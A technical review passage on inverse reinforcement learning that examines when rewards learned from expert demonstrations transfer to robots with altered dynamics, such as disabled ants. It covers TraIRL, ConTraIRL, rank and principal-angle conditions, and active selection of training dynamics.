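TraIRL does not select the torso by hand. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses data into a short code and learns to reconstruct the data from that code. One encoder compresses the states of all the source ants, while each ant has its own decoder. Training maximises

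Σᵢ ( E[ log qᵢ(τᵢ|z) ] − λ · KL( p(z|τᵢ) ‖ N(0,1) ) )

where τᵢ is a trajectory from ant i, z is the code, p is the shared encoder and qᵢ is that ant's decoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second limits how much information the code can carry, by keeping it close to a standard normal distribution. A fixed peculiarity of one ant, such as a leg that always hangs at the same angle, can be stored in that ant's decoder and left out of the code.

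The method then learns a reward from the code alone. A discriminator estimates the Wasserstein distance between the learner's codes and the expert's, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The method updates the reward to reduce this distance. On the target ant, the encoder converts each new state into a code, and the reward function scores that code.

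Gui and Doshi report that such rewards trained successful behaviour in new versions of their tasks. This is evidence of transfer between injuries, but the test differs from Fu and colleagues' because the learner has already seen how experts move with disabled legs. A disabled pair is therefore not an entirely new kind of change.

The approach assumes that what the source bodies have in common is what matters for the task, and whether this holds depends on the choice of bodies. If one source ant has lost both front legs and the other has lost both left legs, the right rear leg works in both, so the code could include its pushing as part of the task. The reward might then fail on an ant whose right rear leg is disabled. If one source had instead lost its front legs and the other its rear legs, no leg would work in both, and this mistake would be less likely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's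 guarantee for learning from two bodies likewise requires the experts' dynamics to be sufficiently different.

The torso's movement also depends partly on the injury. The intact ant travels sideways, while Fu and colleagues' disabled ant has to turn first. A reward that includes the direction the torso faces could discourage that turn. The useful part of the torso's state is its speed towards the destination, which is also the main part of the true reward in these tasks. The benchmark therefore suits the argument for a torso-based reward unusually well. In a task such as kicking a ball or stepping quietly, the legs' movement would be part of the goal, and a reward based on the torso would leave that out.

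The TraIRL paper also states that rewards from the earlier methods AIRL and f-IRL cannot train new policies from scratch. This is too strong for f-IRL, because new policies trained on its rewards achieved 82 per cent on the ordinary ant.

A newer method, *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026), separates a task's dynamics from its goal. It learns from demonstrations of the target task's dynamics with another goal, and of the target task's goal under other dynamics, but gets no full demonstrations of the two together. For example, it might learn from a disabled ant running backwards and an intact ant running forwards, and then have to make the disabled ant run forwards.

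One network, Φ_d, encodes what states have in common when the dynamics are the same, and another, Φ_g, does this for goals. Training pulls together the codes of expert states that share a factor and a stage of the task, and pushes the others apart. The reward for a state s at stage ψ is

r̂(s,d,g,ψ) = Φ_d(s,d) · z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s,g) · z_g(ψ)

where z_d and z_g are the average codes of expert states with the same dynamics or the same goal. A robot therefore earns more when it resembles both the experts that share its body and the experts that share its goal. Gui and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods such as PEMIRL (2019), which infers a single hidden description of each task and uses it to adapt the reward and the policy.

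ConTraIRL achieved the highest normalised return on all four MuJoCo tasks in the study and did best on simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person. But it needs far more information than AIRL did. Its reward takes the body's dynamics as an input, so the reward differs between bodies. The environment must also label each stage, such as standing, walking or running, and an expert must supply a few states from the target task. A robot with an unforeseen injury would have no demonstrations on its damaged body and no expert to supply those states.

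## How many bodies must be observed before a reward transfers?

Methods such as TraIRL learn from experts with different injuries, on the assumption that several bodies constrain a reward better than one. For small tasks with finitely many states and actions, theorists have worked out when this holds. Two bodies can be enough to determine a reward that works on every other body, but only if their dynamics differ in the right way.

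### What one expert leaves undetermined

Suppose we know an expert's policy perfectly and the expert maximises reward plus entropy. As described earlier, the policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state.

In a task with 16 states, one of these 16 numbers only adds a constant to the reward, which is usually harmless. The other 15 depend on the body's dynamics and can lead to the wrong policy on a new body. Learning the reward from more bodies can eliminate these 15. Unlike making the reward depend only on the state, this lets the learned reward include an effort penalty.

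### How a second body removes the ambiguity

In Fu and colleagues' three-state example, the true reward is for returning from A and the learned reward is for choosing action a. Both explain an expert for whom a leads to A. If we also watched an expert for whom a leads to B, we would see it choose b, which only the true reward explains.

Even these two experts don't fully determine the reward. Like the earlier robot that could only alternate between two states, they would behave the same if we added 1 to the reward for each action in S and subtracted 1 from the reward for each move back to S. To detect that change, we would need to observe a body that can do something else, such as stay in A.

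To state a general test, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. Let v be a vector of potentials, one per state, and let E be the matrix of the same shape as P for which Ev repeats each state's potential for every action available there. Shaping then changes the reward by (E − γP)v, up to sign.

The first expert, whose body has dynamics P₀, narrows the reward down to the true reward plus (E − γP₀)v₀ for some potentials v₀. The second expert does the same with P₁ and v₁. A wrong reward can therefore explain both experts only if its error has both forms:

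(E − γP₀)v₀ = (E − γP₁)v₁

This equation always holds if v₀ and v₁ are the same constant. It has no other solutions if and only if

rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

The square brackets join the two matrices side by side, giving 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent columns, and it can't reach 2|S| because of the constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit this condition to a 2022 paper by Paul Rolland and colleagues.

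With 16 states and 4 actions, the rank must be 31. Each policy supplies 48 numbers, and only 63 are needed to determine the reward up to a constant, so two experts could easily provide enough information. The rank condition fails when the second expert repeats what the first showed.

This can happen even if the two bodies are very different. In a task with two states, 0 and 1, suppose the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 on one body and 0.25 on the other, whatever the agent does. Every transition probability differs by 0.5, but both experts choose at random because their actions don't affect the next state. More generally, a second expert adds nothing if the change of body shifts the next-state probabilities by the same amounts for every state and action. The shift then changes the expected future value of all actions equally, so the expert has no reason to behave differently.

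### Two bodies that differ too little

The rank condition assumes we know both experts' policies exactly. Real demonstrations only let us estimate them, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition then guarantees very little. They extend the two-state example from the earlier discussion of random transitions, in which state 1 earns a reward of 1 and state 0 earns nothing. The first expert's body moves to state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever its current state and action. The second expert's body moves there with probability 0.25, except after action 0 in state 0, when the probability is 0.25 + β.

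For any β above zero, the rank is 3, as the condition requires. The second expert slightly avoids action 0 in state 0, because that action makes the expert more likely to stay where there is no reward. If the reward were reversed, so that state 1 earned −1, the expert would slightly prefer action 0. The table gives the solution for three values of β. Its last column is the number of decisions we would have to observe in state 0 before the gap between the two predictions was twice the sampling error.

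| β | Share of action 0 under the true reward | Share of action 0 under the reversed reward | Decisions needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 50.2% | About 49,000 |
| 0.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | About 450 |
| 0.75 | 29% | 77% | About 4 |

At β = 0.01, the first expert is optimal under the reversed reward, and the second expert's return is only about 0.0001 below the best possible. An IRL algorithm with a realistic number of demonstrations could easily infer the reversed reward.

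The mistake becomes serious on a third body, the altered one from the earlier example, where the reversed reward lowers true return by about 4.81. The second expert provided some evidence against the reversed reward, but far too little to be useful.

### Measuring how different two bodies are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

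Here, each space contains all the potential shaping for one body. The first angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constant. The second angle is zero when the rank condition fails and positive when it holds. If the second angle is positive but small, some shaping for one body is almost the same as shaping for the other, so the two experts together barely constrain that shaping. In the two-state example, the second angle is about 0.4 degrees when β is 0.01, 4 degrees when β is 0.1 and 36 degrees when β is 0.75.

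#### Two experts

Suppose that each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. If the second angle between their bodies is θ₂, a policy trained with that reward on any body with the same states and actions is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

below the best true return, including the entropy bonus. The constants η and σ depend on the task and on the form of entropy regularisation.

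The formula has a geometric explanation. In the two-state example, if we ignore constants, each expert narrows the reward down to a line. Errors in estimating the policy widen each line into a strip, and the learned reward can be anywhere in the overlap. The overlap is small and surrounds the true reward when the strips cross at a wide angle, but it stretches far from the true reward when they are almost parallel. With the other constants unchanged, reducing β from 0.75 to 0.01 makes the bound about 9,000 times larger.

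The bound guarantees transfer in principle but is far too loose to plan an experiment with. With ordinary entropy and the known values of the constants, the bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is more than a trillion times ε̂. It also gets looser as the expert becomes less random, because a nearly deterministic expert takes inferior actions too rarely for their frequencies to show how much worse they are. Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, avoids the exponential growth, but its constants are also large.

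#### One expert

With a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee transfer only to bodies similar to the expert's. The relevant quantity is now the largest principal angle, θmax, between the source and target bodies. The loss is at most

2 · max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θmax ) / η

where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. More demonstrations reduce ε̂, but they don't reduce the second term. Even with perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, the guarantee weakens as the target body becomes less like the source.

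Similar transition probabilities guarantee a small angle, but the known bound is useful only when they are very close. With γ = 0.99, 16 states and 4 actions, the sine of the largest angle is at most 198 times the difference between the two transition matrices, measured by the most that difference can stretch a unit vector. Once the difference exceeds about 0.005, the bound no longer rules out any angle, though the angle can still be small. In the two-state example, the bodies that move to state 0 with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 have very different matrices but an angle of zero, so a reward learned on one transfers perfectly to the other.

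These two results suggest that the two source bodies should be as different as possible if we want a reward that works everywhere, but that if we can observe only one expert, its body should be as similar as possible to the target.

#### A test in a windy grid

An experiment with a simulated grid supports the result for two experts. Wind pushed the agent one extra cell with probability β, towards the north for one expert and the east for the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied β from 0.01 to 1 and collected between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. They then tested the learned reward in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each command moved the agent in a different direction. The windless test resembles a change to the agent's own body, since the controls change but the world stays intact.

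Stronger winds increased the second principal angle between the experts' dynamics, and transfer improved in both new grids. More demonstrations also improved transfer. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's original analysis, halving ε̂ takes about four times as many demonstrations. They later proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that about twice as many are enough when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

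### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If demonstrations are hard to collect and the robot is easy to change, it makes sense to choose bodies on which the expert's behaviour will be most informative. A laboratory can alter an object's mass or a surface's friction in minutes, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that picks one option from a fixed set of dynamics, watches the expert act under it and then picks again.

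If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner only has to estimate the weights. For each body, one can calculate how strongly the optimal policy would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate a combination if the policy responds to it strongly, but no number of demonstrations will help if the policy doesn't respond at all. The policy doesn't respond to potential shaping or to rewards in states that the body can't reach.

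#### Information gain

The *information gain* of a body compares what the expert would show there with what the learner already knows:

g(P) = ‖ H^(−½) H_P H^(−½) ‖

The matrix H_P describes the information from one demonstration on body P, and H is the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far. If H has no inverse, the method uses a generalised inverse. The norm depends on the combination of weights for which the new information is largest relative to the old.

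Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about the first weight and 2 about the second. A demonstration on one body would add 5 units about the first weight, so its gain is 5/100 = 0.05. A demonstration on another body would add 1 unit about the second weight, so its gain is 1/2 = 0.5. The second body is the better choice even though it provides less information in total.

The gain depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. Villin and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the bodies. Once the estimated reward is accurate enough, the learner uses it to estimate each body's gain and always picks the body with the highest estimate. They prove that the loss from using the current reward estimate on a body is at most roughly that body's gain multiplied by a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Choosing the body with the highest gain therefore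 means choosing the one with the weakest guarantee.

#### Two kinds of error

For a new body outside the set, the guarantee has two terms:

loss ≲ d*·d_U/(nm) + g⊥(P)·B²

The learner makes n choices and sees m demonstrations after each, so the first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the available bodies can reveal, and d* measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to their information. The formula omits constants and logarithms. It also doesn't depend on the number of available bodies, so adding redundant ones doesn't slow learning after the warm-up, although it does lengthen the warm-up.

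The second term is a bias that only a better set of bodies can fix. B limits the size of the weights, and g⊥(P) measures how much the best behaviour on the new body depends on combinations that none of the available bodies reveal. For example, if every available robot is too weak to climb a staircase, no demonstration can show whether the expert would want to be at the top. A stronger robot trained with the learned reward might then make the wrong choice.

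### Tests on a thousand unseen dynamics

Villin and colleagues tested these ideas on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had ten training dynamics and received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. They then tested it on 1,000 new dynamics and scored it by its largest loss. They repeated the experiment 20 times, and the standard errors were below 0.5.

The experiments used two kinds of varied training set. The "uniformly diverse" sets came from a search for dynamics that all differed equally from one another. The "arbitrarily diverse" sets mixed some dynamics that resembled one another with others that were unlike the rest. The table gives the average worst loss, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

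| Method | Training dynamics it learned from | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice throughout | Chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase method | Each in turn, then chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier way of choosing) | Chosen by the learner | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
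| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

#### A reward that transferred worse than a copied policy

IRL trained on one set of dynamics did worse than behavioural cloning, which used the same copied policy on all 1,000 new dynamics. This held for both kinds of training set, and the gap was many times the standard error. Learning a reward therefore does not guarantee better transfer than copying behaviour, even when the learner can find the exact best policy for that reward.

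The disabled-ant experiments usually gave the opposite result, and the two tasks differ in ways that could explain this. In the random problems, every combination of state and action had its own reward, which stayed the same when the dynamics changed. An action with a high immediate reward therefore kept that reward, and a copied policy kept choosing it. The ant's reward comes mostly from speed, so a command to a disabled leg loses its benefit. The IRL method in the random problems could also assign any reward to each action in each state, which leaves the most room for shaping. Fu and colleagues' successful reward was instead a weighted sum of state measurements.

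An error in a learned reward can also do more damage than an error in a copied policy. Training a new policy on the reward steers it toward states where the reward is too high, whereas a copied policy reaches those states only by accident.

#### More bodies helped more than choosing between them

On the uniformly diverse sets, going through the ten dynamics in turn reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Choosing between them reduced it to 2.93, so most of the benefit came from seeing several bodies.

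The choice of which dynamics to demonstrate mattered more on the arbitrarily diverse sets, where round-robin scored 19.59 and the two-phase method 13.63. Cycling through all ten dynamics wastes demonstrations if several are nearly redundant. The active learner concentrated on the most isolated dynamics and on about five that had a lot in common with the rest.

In these tests, skipping the warm-up phase gave slightly better results on both kinds of set, although the mathematical guarantee depends on that phase. A warm-up that used a third of the budget increased the worst loss on the arbitrarily diverse training dynamics by about 15 per cent.

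#### Imitation from several bodies

RIME imitates experts with different dynamics to produce one policy meant to work under all of them, without learning a reward to transfer. On the uniformly diverse sets it scored 4.91, much closer to the multi-body reward methods than to any method that learned from a single body. Much of the reward methods' advantage over simple copying therefore comes from the variety of demonstrations and doesn't require a reward.

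On the arbitrarily diverse sets, RIME scored 24.47, worse than behavioural cloning from one body. A single policy has to compromise when different bodies need different actions, as in the earlier two-leg example. RIME's task was also harder, because its policy was used without further training, while the reward methods computed a new policy for each of the 1,000 new dynamics with full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

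#### The angles did not predict the scores

The principal angles between the training dynamics don't explain why the uniformly diverse sets gave better results than the arbitrarily diverse ones. The search for uniformly diverse sets aimed for a second angle of 45 degrees between every pair but achieved an average of 0.03 radians, or less than 2 degrees. The arbitrarily diverse sets averaged 0.57 radians, about 33 degrees. They should have done better if the angle between pairs determined transfer, but their losses were more than four times as large.

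This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives an upper limit on the loss from two experts. Ten bodies together can rule out an error that no two of them could rule out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that their bound, applied to the best pair, may be very loose when there are more than two experts. The angle between pairs is therefore a poor guide to choosing a larger group of bodies. Information gain is better because it measures what each body would add to all the previous demonstrations.

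#### Learning from bodies that cannot do the task

In another test, an agent had to reach and wait at one of three goals in a small maze, and the learner could choose from 100 layouts. Without a warm-up, the active method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as round-robin did with 100.

The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that no square it could reach was more valuable than another. Demonstrations in which the expert fails can therefore rule out rewards that are consistent with its successes. Demonstrations on a badly damaged robot could likewise be useful even if the robot can't complete its task, provided that the expert still does its best with the abilities the robot has left.

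### One source body and a known target

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where only one expert is available but the target body is already known. The data are demonstrations from the source body and recorded transitions from the target body, and neither dataset includes rewards.

The user can resolve the ambiguity without observing a second expert by assuming a value for the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A common choice is to assume that one particular action earns zero reward in every state. This supplies exactly one number per state, which is what potential shaping leaves undetermined.

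The accuracy of the learned reward depends on this assumption. An ant that is already moving forward earns reward for its speed even without commands, so a user would be wrong to assume that sending no commands always earns zero. Under that assumption, the learned reward would differ from the true one by shaping that depends on the intact ant's dynamics, so the original problem would remain.

If the assumption is correct, the remaining difficulty is limited data. The obvious approach estimates the reward from the source, freezes it and then solves the target task. Any error in solving the source equations then causes a proportional error in the target solution. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both bodies together, which cancels the proportional error and leaves only smaller, higher-order ones. An error of 0.1 would then matter on the scale of 0.01. Both approaches still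 have other sampling errors, including those from too few transitions. Hao and colleagues tested both in a simulator of sepsis treatment and report results that agree with the theory.

Solving the equations together adjusts the source estimate to suit one particular target, so the estimate can't be used as the frozen reward in the transfer test described earlier. The guarantee requires the source data to include the states and actions that the best target policy would use, but an intact ant's demonstrations may contain very little of the turning and crawling that suits a disabled ant.

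### How far this is from robots

Most of these results apply to tasks with few enough states and actions for a computer to list. If each of the ant's eight hinges had only ten possible angles and ten possible speeds, the hinges alone would have 10¹⁶ possible states, and the matrices in the rank condition would need even more rows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have extended the single-expert theory of reward identification to continuous states and actions, but their error rates are for demonstrations under one fixed set of dynamics. None of these guarantees covers the neural networks that TraIRL uses.

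The computation would also be much larger. In the random problems, Villin and colleagues used 100 updates for each estimate of the reward, and each update required an optimal policy for every body observed so far. With ten bodies, that is 1,000 policies per estimate. If each policy took a million training steps, as Arnob's ant policies did, one estimate would take a billion steps. Villin and colleagues suggest improving the existing policies slightly after each update instead, which would take less computation.

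A reward made from a few known features is easier to learn, because shaping can mislead the learner only if those features can represent the shaping. If a designer knows that the ant's reward consists of a bonus for speed and a penalty for effort, the learner has only two weights to find, and observing one body might be enough. But if the true reward also depends on something else, such as noise, no combination of those two weights will be correct.

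The expert must also pursue the same reward nearly optimally on every body. If it is still learning to walk with a damaged leg, its mistakes look like preferences. Villin and colleagues prove that a modest departure from optimal behaviour adds an error of corresponding size to the result, which further demonstrations can't remove.

Finally, every body must have the same states and actions, which excludes an ant that has lost a leg entirely. An ant with longer legs is described by the same measurements, but we can't learn the reward at its new torso heights from normal ants, however many demonstrations we collect.
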